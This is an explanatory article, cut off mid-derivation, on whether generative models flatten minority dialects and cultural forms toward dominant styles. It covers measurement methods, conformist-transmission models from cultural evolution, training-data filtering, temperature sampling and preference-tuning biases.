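# Do generative models flatten minority cultural forms toward dominant styles?

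## What does it mean for a generative model to flatten a cultural form?

Generative models, such as ChatGPT and DALL-E, are computer programs that produce text, images, music or video on request. Developers build them from very large collections of human work, in which some dialects, traditions and values appear far more often than others. Researchers in linguistics, sociology and computer science have asked whether the models wear down the rarer ones, both in the models' output and in the work of people who use them. This is usually called flattening. The term covers several different things, and a finding about one is often no evidence about the others.

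### How developers train and sample a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During pretraining, developers run the model over a huge collection of text and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that actually came next receives a higher probability. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole passage. A model therefore amounts to a probability distribution over all the texts it could produce, as *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) describes it. Image models learn from pictures with captions, and music models from recordings.

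A pretrained language model continues text but does not reliably answer requests, so developers train it further. Instruction tuning trains it on example requests with suitable answers, and preference tuning uses people's or other models' judgements of which answers are better.

The software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and two settings affect the draw. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely, and a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. A top-p setting of 0.9 keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up about 90% of the probability and drops the rest. If a regional word is among the dropped tokens, it cannot appear at that point in the sentence, however many times the user asks, so a model can have learned a form and still never produce it.

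### Dominant and minority forms

A cultural form is a learned way of doing something that people can pass on, such as a dialect feature, a verse form, a style of dress, a musical scale or a value. A minority form is rare in a model's training data, however many people use it. A dominant form is the most common one in that data, or the one with the most institutional prestige.

Indian English shows why the definition refers to the pool. About 128 million people in India spoke English as a first, second or third language in 2011, roughly twice the population of the United Kingdom. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports the server locations of 175,000 pages from C4, a widely used collection of English web text. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the pages. Servers in India hosted 3.4% as many as those in the United States, or less than 2% of the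 total. Hosting is a rough guide to where a page comes from, because an Indian website may be hosted abroad. *AboutMe* (2024), which uses the locations that websites give on their "about" pages, ranks India third, but the United States and the United Kingdom still account for most of the sites. A page from India may not contain any Indian English, so the share of text with distinctively Indian features is probably smaller than either count suggests.

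The most prestigious form of a language is not always the most frequent. Schools, courts and newspapers in India, Nigeria and Australia adopted British conventions, yet British English is rarer than American English in training text. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compared 1,813 matched pairs of American and British variants and found that the American ones were more common in all six pretraining collections and all 21 post-training datasets they examined. In the post-training data, American variants made up 76% of nearly 29 million occurrences. Whether British English counts as a dominant or a minority form can therefore depend on whether it is compared with Indian or American English.

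A form can also be dominant without being in the majority. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) reports that the United States has the largest share of several collections of captioned images, with 14% to 21% of the captions that could be matched to a country. In one collection, CC12M, Iceland has the largest share at 10%, possibly because the same websites or captions recur many times.

### Omission, replacement, caricature and homogenization

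Flattening is the loss of a minority form's distinctive features in favour of a dominant form. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, 2025) divides the related idea of cultural erasure into omission and simplification. Describing the evidence on generative models requires a finer division.

Omission means that the form, or an essential part of it, does not appear. *CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding. Image models often draw the couple but leave out the sacred fire or the priest, which the request did not mention but anyone who knows the ceremony would expect.

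In replacement, a dominant form takes the minority form's place. *The Algorithmic Unconscious* (2026) illustrates this, but does not measure it, with the example of a speaker of Darija, the everyday Arabic of Morocco, whose language is turned into Modern Standard Arabic. Replacement can leave the facts unchanged. Chang (2026), writing about the Hakka language in Taiwan in *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, notes that a sentence may convey the same information after it has lost its dialect words, kinship terms and forms of politeness.

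Caricature keeps the form recognizable through a few exaggerated or wrong features. In the definition from *CoMPosT* (2023), the exaggeration also makes the subject easier to identify. A caricature of a dialect is therefore, in one respect, further from the standard language than the real dialect is.

Homogenization means that outputs become more alike, whether or not they move toward a dominant style. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tuned a small language model on an example that compared time to a sandwich, then asked it for metaphors about time. It still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. That is strikingly little variety, but it doesn't show a shift toward a dominant culture, because the river metaphor is no more American than Indian.

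Writers define these terms differently. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) uses "flattening" for any narrow representation of a culture and treats stereotyping as one variety of it. By this definition, a caricature counts as flattening even when it includes nothing from a dominant form.

### The choice of baseline

A loss is always relative to a baseline. Suppose someone prompts an image model with "a wedding" 100 times. The prompt names no culture, so the pictures are the model's default output. The figures in this table are invented.

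| | White gown | Hindu ceremony | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's 100 pictures | 80 | 8 | 12 |
| Wedding pictures in the training data, per 100 | 80 | 8 | 12 |
| 100 people in Ohio, given the same request | 90 | 4 | 6 |
| Weddings in the world, per 100 | 25 | 20 | 55 |

Whether the same set of pictures shows flattening depends on what it is compared with. The pictures closely match the training data. They overrepresent Hindu ceremonies relative to the 100 people in Ohio, but would underrepresent them if those people lived in Delhi. Compared with weddings worldwide, the model has reduced the number of Hindu ceremonies from 20 to 8.

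The right baseline depends on the question. Comparing a model's output with its training data shows what the model itself adds. Rios-Sialer likewise separates gaps in the data from the amplification of those gaps. Researchers who study cultural evolution draw a similar distinction between copying forms in proportion to their frequency and conformist transmission, in which people copy the majority form disproportionately often. Comparing the output with human answers to the same request shows what changes when a model does the work in a person's place. For people asking whether a widely used service represents them fairly, the relevant baseline is the world's population.

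Some studies use equal shares as the baseline instead. In *Common to Whom?* (2026), models answered multiple-choice questions about Indian customs with no region named. An even spread over five regions would give each about 20%. The models chose customs from Central India in 25% to 29% of cases and customs from West India in 13% to 18%. Equal shares do not account for regional differences in population, so this result alone does not show that the models favour Central India beyond its share of the population.

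*On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) defines erasure relative to what a system's output ought to reflect. Anyone who alleges erasure must identify what has lost emphasis, where the loss shows, what knowledge the output ought to reflect, a better alternative, and the social or historical pattern that makes that alternative better. A translation does not erase a fact that was absent from the original, but people may reasonably expect a general question-answering system to draw on knowledge written in other languages, even if its developers trained it only on English. On this view, a system that faithfully reproduces its training data can still commit erasure, because the expectation depends on the system's purpose.

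Images generated for the prompt "a Hindu wedding" need to be compared with yet another baseline, the range of real Hindu weddings. If a model produces a hundred pictures of the same red sari under the same canopy, it leaves out most of that range, even though nothing in the pictures comes from a rival tradition.

### Four common measures

Many studies rely on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text or picture. A program called an encoder produces them. Researchers compare two embeddings by their cosine, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The average cosine over all pairs in a group measures how alike its members are.

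Cosine similarity takes little compute and works on millions of texts, but it can miss changes of style. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had language models polish texts that people had written. In 87% of cases the cosine between the original and the new version was above 0.95. Yet the variance in writing complexity, a measure of how much the texts differed in style, fell by 21% to 50%. A high average cosine also doesn't show whether the texts drifted toward American English or toward something else. Urman and colleagues address this by measuring the distance between the output for each country and the output for the same request with no country named, which shows which country is closest to the default. However, a large distance may come from accurate local detail or from caricature.

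Counts of cultural markers can show which style a work leans toward. For text, Nayeem and Rafiei use a list of American and British variants. Such a list misses any marker that isn't on it, and some markers are ambiguous, since formal American writing also uses "catalogue" and "dialogue". Nayeem and Rafiei therefore built a second measure, which compares how often runs of two to five words appear in American and British books. It classified about 93% of 1,500 news passages correctly. But it divides all the evidence between those two varieties, so it cannot detect an expression found only in Indian English.

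Caricature is also a problem for counts of cultural markers, because stereotyped output contains many of them. Automatic scores of how well an image matches its caption have the same problem. *Culture in Action* (Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka, 2025) found that these scores rise with exaggeration, whereas human ratings of cultural accuracy do not. The paper proposes separate counts of expected elements that are present, elements with no basis in the culture, and stereotyped elements that are more pronounced than in real photographs. A score combining these counts agreed with human judges better than existing measures did. However, language models draw up the list of expected elements, and they may omit the customs that are rare in their training data.

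Another approach is to train a classifier to predict an author's group or traits from a text, then run it on text that a model has written or revised. If accuracy drops, the features that marked the group have gone. Sourati and colleagues use this method for personality, political leaning and empathy. The method is a poor test for caricature, which makes a group easier to identify under the definition in *CoMPosT*. A classifier may identify a dialect more accurately from a crude imitation than from the speech of people who grew up with it.

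Members of a culture can judge qualities that automatic measures miss. Nayak and colleagues recruited raters who were nationals of the country in question, had been born there and had spent most of their childhood there, and three of them rated each picture. Their agreement was modest, between 0.28 and 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement presumably reflects real differences within a culture about what a ceremony requires. The study also uses country as a proxy for culture, but a rater from Tamil Nadu may never have been to a Punjabi wedding. And a person who looks at one picture at a time cannot notice when a model produces nearly the same picture every time.

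### Embedding similarity and text length

The embedding measure also responds to the length of the texts, which has nothing to do with culture. By 2023, researchers had reported that embeddings of longer texts tend to resemble one another whatever the texts say. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) re-examined an earlier study by Liu of 6.06 million Reddit comments to find out how far this can distort a result about homogenization. The earlier study had found that conservative users' comments became more alike after ChatGPT appeared, by 0.0081 on the cosine scale, while liberal users' comments changed far less. It used an encoder, DeBERTa-v3, that was never trained to compare sentences.

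To test the measure, Liu and Shu took 20,000 long comments and cut each one to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, so that only length varied while authors and topics stayed the same. The average cosine rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, an increase eight times as large as the reported effect. With BGE, an encoder trained for sentence comparison, the average rose even more, from 0.452 to 0.612. With mpnet, another such encoder, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

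The reason lies in the arithmetic. For *n* embeddings scaled to length 1, with sum *s*, the average cosine over all pairs is

H = (|s|² − n) / (n(n − 1)),

which for large *n* is almost exactly the squared length of the average embedding. Anything that all the texts share makes it bigger. With DeBERTa, longer comments lie closer to one common direction, so H grows as comments get longer.

On Reddit, conservative users' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. Measured similarity fell and levelled off with comment length. The earlier study projected the falling trend beyond 2022, so the levelling off looked like a rise. As a check, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, which removed all information about topic, politics and date. This placebo reproduced 81% of the difference between the two camps. On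 two technical sites of the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, where answers grew longer after ChatGPT, the placebo also reproduced all of an apparent homogenization.

The finding does not discredit embedding studies in general. Liu and Shu rated 31 of them for exposure to the problem and put ten at medium risk or higher, including six of the 12 that compared different periods. None of the 14 studies that used a sentence encoder or a commercial embedding service to compare texts from the same period was at risk.

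A study can correct for length by comparing texts only within the same length band. When Liu and Shu sorted the Reddit comments into five length bands and averaged the results, the difference between the camps was no longer statistically significant under any of the three encoders. They also recommend using more than one encoder trained for sentence comparison and reporting a length placebo beside the main result.

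Another common remedy, subtracting the average embedding from every text and rescaling the remainder to length 1, can reverse a result. Liu and Shu applied it to an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which writers who received a story idea from AI produced stories more alike than those of unaided writers. The effect appeared with all three encoders before the correction and reversed with all three after it. The AI-assisted stories lay closer to the overall average, so the subtraction left small remainders, which the rescaling magnified. Measuring each text's squared distance from its own group's average avoids the rescaling, and doing so restored the original effect.

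## When does copying the majority make minority forms disappear?

People pick up most of their language, music and manners from others, so the survival of a form depends partly on whom each generation copies. Researchers in cultural evolution study this with mathematics from population genetics, treating a cultural form somewhat like a gene variant whose share of a population rises or falls over generations. The geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and the biologist Marcus Feldman set out much of the method in *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981). Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson then proposed that culture is a second inheritance system alongside the genes (Buskes, *Light Will Be Thrown*, 2016). Their book, *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), has a chapter on learners who respond to how common a form is.

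Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, distinguish unbiased copying from conformist transmission using the example of a behaviour that 60% of a population performs. Under unbiased copying, such as copying a random person or one's mother, 60% of the next generation will perform it too. Under conformist transmission, which favours the majority form, the 60% might become 65%. If no other force acts, the share keeps rising until the alternatives disappear.

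### A learner with three role models

In Boyd and Richerson's simplest model, each learner observes three random members of the previous generation. A share *p* of that generation uses one form, and the rest use a single alternative.

| Role models who use the form | Probability of this sample | Chance that the learner adopts the form |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | p³ | 1 |
| 2 | 3p²(1 − p) | 2/3 + D/3 |
| 1 | 3p(1 − p)² | 1/3 − D/3 |
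| 0 | (1 − p)³ | 0 |

*D* is the strength of conformity. At D = 0, a learner who sees two users among three people adopts the form two times in three, which is unbiased copying. At D = 1, the learner always sides with the two. Multiplying the two chances in each row and adding up the rows gives *p′*, the share in the next generation:

p′ = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the population is evenly split and falls to zero when everyone does the same thing, because learners can favour a majority only if their role models disagree. The factor 2p − 1 sets the direction of change. It is negative when fewer than half the people use the form and positive when more than half do.

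The share stops changing at 0, 1/2 and 1. If D is positive, 1/2 is unstable, so a form held by slightly more than half the population spreads to everyone, and a form held by slightly less dies out.

Suppose that 20% of people use a form and D is 0.5. The change is 0.5 × 0.16 × (−0.6) = −0.048, so the share falls to 0.152. In the next generation it falls to 0.107, and by the seventh it is below 1%, even if the form is in no way worse than its rival. For a rare form the rule is close to p′ = (1 − D)p, so at D = 0.5 the form loses about half its users each generation.

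Conformity has more effect when learners observe more people. Mesoudi (2018), in *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation*, considers three forms with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. A fully conformist learner who observes ten people adopts the most common form with a probability of 0.715. If the learner observes 100 people, the probability rises to 0.99, because a large sample almost always shows which form is most common.

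### More than two forms

Denton, Liberman and Feldman (2022), in *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity*, extend the three-person rule to any number of forms. If form *i* has the share pᵢ, then

pᵢ′ = pᵢ + D pᵢ(pᵢ − Σpⱼ²)

The sum Σpⱼ² is the chance that two random people use the same form. Under conformity, a form gains if its share is above that number and loses if it is below. If one form has 30% of the population and fourteen others have 5% each, the sum is 12.5%, so the leading form grows even though 70% of people use something else. A runner-up can also grow for a time, but Denton and colleagues prove that the form with the largest initial share eventually displaces the rest. If several forms tie for the lead, they end with equal shares and all the others disappear.

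Another version raises every share to a power *a*, the sharpening exponent, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

pᵢ′ = pᵢᵃ / Σpⱼᵃ

An exponent of 1 means unbiased copying, and anything above 1 means conformist copying. At 1.5, a form with a 20% share and a single rival drops to about 11% in one generation, because odds of 1 to 4 become odds of 1 to 8. Over the next two generations it falls to 4.2% and then 0.9%. Under the three-person rule, a rare form loses a roughly constant fraction of its users each generation, but here that fraction grows. Even an exponent of 1.1 lets the most common form take over, although a form that starts at 60% against one rival needs 26 generations to reach 99%. Sampling from a language model at temperature *T* likewise raises the token probabilities to the power 1/T, so a temperature of 0.67 corresponds to an exponent of about 1.5.

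*Modelling cultural evolution* (Jansson, 2026) simulates diners who choose among five restaurants with no information about the food. When each newcomer copies a random diner, some restaurants fill up more than others, but the busiest one changes during the evening. When newcomers favor busy restaurants more than proportionally (an exponent above 1), a single restaurant comes to dominate.

### Chance, innovation and content bias

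Unbiased copying keeps a form's share constant only on average, so in a finite population a rare form can disappear by chance. If one person in a village of 100 uses a form, and each of the 100 people in the next generation copies a random villager, the probability that nobody copies that person is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. With five users, the risk is only 0.6% in the first generation, but the share keeps changing at random, and if it reaches zero there is no one left to copy. In the long run, a form that starts at 5% has a 95% chance of vanishing and a 5% chance of replacing all the others. Geneticists call this process drift, and it is slow in large populations.

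Drift is much faster when one teacher, leader or broadcaster instructs many learners. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman also studied this case, called one-to-many transmission. If one randomly chosen member of the population teaches everyone else their own form, a form with a 5% share has a 95% chance of disappearing in one generation, even if learners don't favor the majority form.

Innovation can keep the total number of forms steady, but a population that replaces one traditional song a year with a new one still loses its traditional songs. Conformity also makes it harder for new forms to spread, because every new form starts out rare.

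Anticonformist learners favour rare forms, which corresponds to a negative D or an exponent below 1. At D = −0.5, a 20% share rises to 24.8%, and the three-person rule leads to equal shares for all the forms present. Denton and colleagues found that with more role models, anticonformity can also produce endless cycles, in which each form becomes popular and then loses favour because it is popular.

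Content bias is a tendency to adopt certain forms because of their own qualities, such as a tune that is easy to remember or a spelling that is quick to type. It can keep a rare form from disappearing, but the rarer the form, the more attractive it must be. One simple way to combine content bias with majority copying is to multiply a form's sharpened weight by its attractiveness relative to its rival. At an exponent of 1.5, a form with a 20% share must be twice as attractive as its rival to hold that share, and a form with a 5% share must be 4.4 times as attractive. In practice, useful forms don't always spread. Henrich and Boyd cite the peoples of New Guinea who did not put feathers on their arrows, although feathers improve an arrow's flight and these peoples had probably seen feathered arrows for centuries.

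Content bias may also favour the dominant form. If teachers prefer standard grammar, its spread among their pupils looks like conformity, since standard grammar is also common in books. Researchers can tell the two apart when the preferred form is rare, because only content bias would still promote it. Content bias may affect images on Artbreeder, a site where people remix one another's AI-generated pictures. Youngblood, Nusz and Simon (2026), in *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions*, found that successive remixes drifted toward themes such as steampunk scenes and alien architecture.

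### How conformist are people?

A person who adopts the majority form 70% of the time, when 70% of people use it, is copying without bias and is not conformist in this technical sense. Claidière, Bowler and Whiten (2012), in *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*, tested whether zoo visitors copy the majority more strongly than this. They invited visitors to answer questions on cards, in writing or with a drawing, and varied the mix of written and drawn cards on display. The display influenced the visitors, but at most in proportion to what they saw. Only a stronger response, which the paper calls hyper-conformity, makes groups more uniform internally and more different from one another.

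Other experiments have found a stronger response. Denton and colleagues review one in which people had to pick the longest of two to six lines, and conformity grew with the number of lines. A two-option experiment may therefore underestimate conformity in matters such as clothing or slang, which offer many options. They also describe a study of children who judged which of two pictures had more dots. The older children conformed, while the younger ones tended to go against others' choices.

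Records of real choices cover longer periods, but researchers have to infer the copying rule from the result. Youngblood (2019), in *Conformity bias in the cultural transmission of music sampling traditions*, did this for drum breaks, the short drum passages that hip-hop and dance producers take from older records. The data cover 1,463 breaks, which 14,387 artists used 38,500 times between 1987 and 2018. The most popular break, from "Amen, Brother" by The Winstons, had more than 3,200 uses by mid-2019. Youngblood simulated populations of artists with different degrees of bias and kept the simulations that best matched the real turnover and diversity of samples. The best estimate indicated weak conformity, at −0.012 (95% interval −0.019 to −0.002) on a scale where 0 is unbiased and negative values are conformist. In a separate classifier made of 1,000 decision trees, 436 trees classified the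 data as conformity, 390 as unbiased copying and 174 as a preference for novelty. The records come from a volunteer-run database that probably misses many rare samples, which could make artists look more conformist than they are.

Results for music vary. Youngblood cites studies that found conformity in the rhythms of Japanese enka songs, a preference for novelty in the dissonant intervals of Western classical music, and unbiased copying in album charts. On the listening site Last.fm, groups with general tastes copied without bias, but groups devoted to a niche such as female-fronted metal were conformist, which suggests that people with minority tastes can follow a strong majority within their own group.

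Popes provide an unusually long record. *Quo nomine vis vocari?* (Lappo and Rosenberg, 2026) compared the names of all 265 with a model in which each new pope either invents a name or copies a random predecessor. It tested the sequence as it stood after each pope from the 44th onward. Unbiased copying was compatible with the data in 83 cases, and the other 139 pointed to conformity. Conformity exponents of 1.11 and 1.25 fit the full sequence as it stood in recent centuries, while values from 1.43 to 2 fit only the early part. However, early popes mostly kept their birth names, so some of that early conformity may reflect how parents named their sons. The 11th to 13th centuries included an anticonformist period. Of the 17 popes from 1046 to 1144, 13 were the second of their name, perhaps to distance themselves from a run of Johns and Benedicts.

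Researchers disagree about how reliably such patterns reveal conformity. Many plot the chance that someone adopts a form against how common it is, and look for an S-shaped curve. Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016), in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, produced the curve in simulations without conformist learners. Smaldino and colleagues (2018) replied in *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission*, rerunning those simulations with other assumptions. The curve then disappeared when learners favored forms for their content, and only a slight version remained when they copied a select few people. The curve is therefore reasonable evidence of conformity only when it is pronounced.

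The majority is harder to identify when values and opinions lie on a spectrum. If half a population is on the far left and half on the far right, the average is a position nobody holds. In *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions*, Denton, Feldman and Johannemann (2026) propose that people are drawn to clusters of common opinions rather than to the average. Under many conditions, their model fits data on human decisions better than models in which people move toward the average.

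These studies suggest that human conformity is often weak and sometimes absent. The calculations with D = 0.5 assume a fairly strong bias rather than a typical measured one.

### Separate groups and a single pool

Although conformity destroys minority forms within a population, it can preserve differences between populations. Henrich and Boyd consider two neighbouring cultures with different ideas about how much a groom's family should pay for a bride. In each culture, 95% of people learn from their own community and 5% from the other. Under unbiased copying, the gap between the cultures steadily closes. Henrich and Boyd put the rate at 5% per generation, but the gap shrinks by 10% because both cultures move toward each other. Conformity can stop this because the few foreign role models are usually in the minority, so learners discount them.

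Mesoudi simulated how much conformity it takes to keep groups distinct when people move between them. The simulations begin with five groups, each with its own form, and use an index that is 1 when groups are completely distinct and 0 when they are indistinguishable. Real attitudes in the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, average about 0.08 on this index. Without conformity, the differences vanished within 300 steps when 1% of people moved at each step, within 30 at 10% and within 10 at 30%. With 10% moving and five role models per learner, a conformist bias of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 kept the index at around 0.35. When more than half the people moved at each step, no amount of conformity kept the groups distinct. The simulated migrants and their descendants also gave up the forms they had brought with them, so the conformity that keeps groups distinct also removes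 minority forms within them.

A minority form therefore depends on being the majority form somewhere, and it loses that position when everyone copies from a single source. In a hypothetical example, suppose a community makes up 5% of a pool and 90% of its members use a form nobody else uses. The form's share of the whole pool is then 4.5%. The table gives the form's share within the community after one generation.

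| Whom the community's members copy | Unbiased copying | Conformist transmission, D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Their own community | 90% | 93.6% |
| The whole pool | 4.5% | 2.5% |

With local role models, conformity strengthens the form. If everyone copies from the pool instead, conformity cuts the form's overall share from 4.5% to about 2.5%. But most of the community's loss comes from pooling alone, which reduces the form's share within the community from 90% to 4.5% because members now encounter it as rarely as everyone else does. So even a source that reproduces the pool perfectly can make a form rare in the community where it was common, if people learn from nothing else.

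People do learn from other sources, so suppose that a fraction *m* of the community's role models come from outside and that none of these use the form. Outside influence multiplies the form's share by 1 − *m*. Conformity multiplies it by at most 1 + D/8, when three quarters of the role models use the form. The form can survive only if the product of these two factors is at least 1, so at D = 0.5, *m* can be no more than about 6%. With 5% of role models from outside, a form that starts at 90% of the community settles at about 89%. With 10%, it falls below half in the tenth generation and then dies out. Full conformity raises the limit to 11%, and larger samples of role models would raise it further. With unbiased copying, any outside influence of this kind eventually eliminates the form, because its share shrinks by the fraction *m* in every generation.

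A community's share of the pool may also be smaller than its share of the population. *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals?* (Morgan, Acerbi and van Leeuwen, 2019) shows that the majority can differ depending on whether learners count the individuals who use a form or the number of times they see it. In training collections, a form's weight depends on how many times it appears, so a news agency that publishes a thousand articles a day has far more weight than a village of storytellers, and a mainly spoken form may have almost none.

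### Machine culture

*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) applies the theory of cultural evolution to artificial intelligence. It defines machine culture as culture that machines mediate or generate, and divides the effects of machines into variation (the supply of different forms), transmission (their passage from one learner to another) and selection (the process by which some spread more than others). The paper is a theoretical overview, and its summary table labels the predicted effects tentative conjectures.

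Machines can add variation. AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go partly by playing against itself, made moves that professionals considered bizarre. After it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, the quality of human play, which had changed little for decades, suddenly improved. Players copied some of its moves and developed others that neither people nor the program had played before. Unlike AlphaGo, language models learn mainly to reproduce human writing, but they can still combine ideas from communities that have little contact with one another.

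On transmission, Brinkmann and colleagues warn that language models poorly represent communities that have little training text. When members of such a community use a model to edit their writing, the model's errors could gradually erode local forms. They also note that people have used language models to help revive endangered languages. Selection happens when recommendation systems choose what people see, when people rate a model's answers during preference tuning, and when users decide which model to use.

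A model with millions of users fits one-to-many transmission well in that the same system answers all of them. Anything missing from the model is missing for every user, whereas a gap in one teacher's knowledge affects one class. But unlike a teacher who knows only one form, a model has learned many and draws among them at random, so a rare form need not vanish in one step. If the draws match each form's share of the pool, users as a whole will still see the rare form, but its own community will see far less of it than it would from neighbours.

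The assumption that role models are independent fits generative models less well. Three answers from one model come from the same set of probabilities, so they are weaker evidence that a word is common than three people using it. A conformist learner who treats the answers as three separate opinions will overestimate the size of the majority.

The pooling argument assumes that everyone receives the same mixture of forms, which is most plausible for default output. A language model's probabilities depend on the text it is given, so someone who writes in a dialect or names a tradition may get forms closer to the local ones. Most people also learn from relatives, teachers and friends, and can reject a suggestion that sounds foreign. How much a community learns from outside matters greatly, as the 6% limit in the illustration shows, and it will differ between, say, business letters and lullabies.

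Brinkmann and colleagues describe two possible futures. Market forces could leave only a few very similar models, which would be closer to the single pool. Or models could become so personalized that each reinforces its user's existing views, which they compare to the Tower of Babel. They suggest that local conformity may help human culture stay diverse, and that machines could probably adopt similar strategies. For minority forms, it matters whether a model adapts to a community or only to an individual. A model that mirrors each user's habits may help a fluent speaker keep using a dialect, but it will not pass the dialect on to the speaker's grandchild who has never written in it.

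## Do models favour common forms beyond their share of the training data?

Suppose a verse form accounts for 20% of the poems on the web, 10% of the poems in a model's training data and 4% of the poems the model writes. The fall from 20% to 10% happened when developers collected and filtered the data, and it would remain even if the model matched the proportions in its training data exactly. The fall from 10% to 4% happened because the model exaggerated the imbalance in that data. Better sampling cannot restore poems that are missing from the training data, so the two falls need different remedies.

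### What web collection and quality filters leave out

Most training text comes from crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and save what they find. Crawlers mostly miss private messages, pages behind a login, and anything people say or sing but never write down. Rios-Sialer calls the resulting collection an archive and traces the first loss of diversity to how developers assemble it, because the archive omits or misrepresents minority groups.

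Developers then discard much of the crawled text. Language detectors remove pages that don't look enough like the language the developers want, and blocklists remove pages containing certain words. Many developers also use a quality classifier, which scores pages by how closely they resemble reference texts such as Wikipedia articles. A transcribed folk tale in dialect can fail any of these tests. *AboutMe* tried ten quality and language filters on websites whose owners had described themselves, and found that language detectors can fail to recognise English pages from some parts of the world.

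Dodge and colleagues found that the blocklist used for C4 removed 42% of the pages that an automatic classifier labelled as African American English, against about 6% of those labelled as white-aligned English. At those rates, a dialect that made up 2% of the pages before filtering would make up about 1.2% afterwards. A model trained on the filtered pages could match their proportions exactly and still underrepresent the dialect.

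### Imperfect learning of rare forms

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the proportions in its data, which amounts to unbiased copying. If one form fills a gap in a sentence 20% of the time and another fills it 80% of the time, the average penalty is lowest, at 0.500, when the model gives the rarer form a probability of 20%. The penalty rises to 0.545 at a probability of 10% and to 0.526 at 30%. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) adopts the working hypothesis that a model's probabilities approximately match its data.

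In practice, models do not match the proportions in their training data, particularly for items they have rarely seen. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) sets out a framework in which a model produces a frequent item even though the prompt points to a rare one. For instance, a model asked about a little-known spring festival might describe Holi instead.

Learning errors don't always favour the majority, however. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. For answers with shares *pᵢ* it equals Σpᵢ², the sum that also appears in the conformity formula for many forms. Suppose that repeated training runs produce models whose shares differ from the true ones by *bᵢ* on average. The expected collision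 probability is then

Σpᵢ² + variance between runs + Σbᵢ² + 2Σpᵢbᵢ

The two middle terms are never negative, so random error makes models too uniform on average. If the true split is 50–50 and half the models learn 60–40 while the other half learn 40–60, each has a collision probability of 0.52 instead of 0.50. The last term can be negative, for example when a model starts with its probabilities spread evenly and has not yet learned which forms are common. It then gives the common forms too little weight and produces too much variety.

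Skobelev and colleagues tested this on artificial languages with known probabilities, fitting 10,000 small models to each. Models that started from random settings were too varied when they had very little training data, and too uniform at most larger sample sizes. They also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities cannot exceed the square root of the model's excess loss, which is how far its average penalty exceeds the lowest achievable one. If the excess loss is 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1, so a model that has learned its target well cannot be much more uniform than the target.

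### Temperature applied word by word

Even if a model has learned the right proportions, sampling can make it overproduce common forms. A temperature below 1 applies the conformist rule to each token, raising the probabilities to a power greater than 1 and then rescaling them to sum to 1. Because this rescaling happens at every token, the result can differ from applying the same exponent to the probabilities of whole answers.

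Suppose that each word is one token and that a model prompted to name a festival outputs "Diwali" 40% of the time. The other 60% of its answers begin with "Saint" and are split evenly among six saints' days. Each saint's day has a 10% share, so Diwali is the most common answer.

| | Diwali | All six saints' days |
|---|---|---|
| Original shares | 40% | 60% |
| Power of 2 applied to whole answers | 73% | 27% |
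| Power of 2 applied word by word (temperature 0.5) | 31% | 69% |

Sharpening the probabilities of whole answers favours Diwali, the most common answer. Low temperature instead sharpens probabilities word by word, which favours the most common first word. It is therefore only roughly equivalent to conformist copying of cultural forms, and can even make the most common form less likely.

Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the hidden markers that structure a chat for an instruction-tuned model make its answers more alike, even at high temperatures.

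### Preference tuning and typicality bias

In *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, Song (2026) describes how preference tuning now often uses another language model as the judge. Song cites evidence that such judges favour longer answers and answers from their own model family.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters introduce a further distortion, which they call typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, so raters may prefer typical text even when a less typical answer is just as good. Zhang and colleagues measure an answer's typicality by its probability under the pretrained model.

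Let *p(y)* be the pretrained model's probability of giving answer *y*, and *u(y)* the answer's true usefulness. The reward that raters give is then

r(y) = u(y) + α log p(y)

where α is the strength of the bias. (Zhang and colleagues also include a noise term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels out.) Tuning looks for new probabilities *q(y)* that earn a high average reward without moving too far from the old ones. It maximizes

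Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log[q(y)/p(y)]

The second sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the distance between the new model and the old one. Developers choose β, the price of moving away. Collecting the terms under one sum gives

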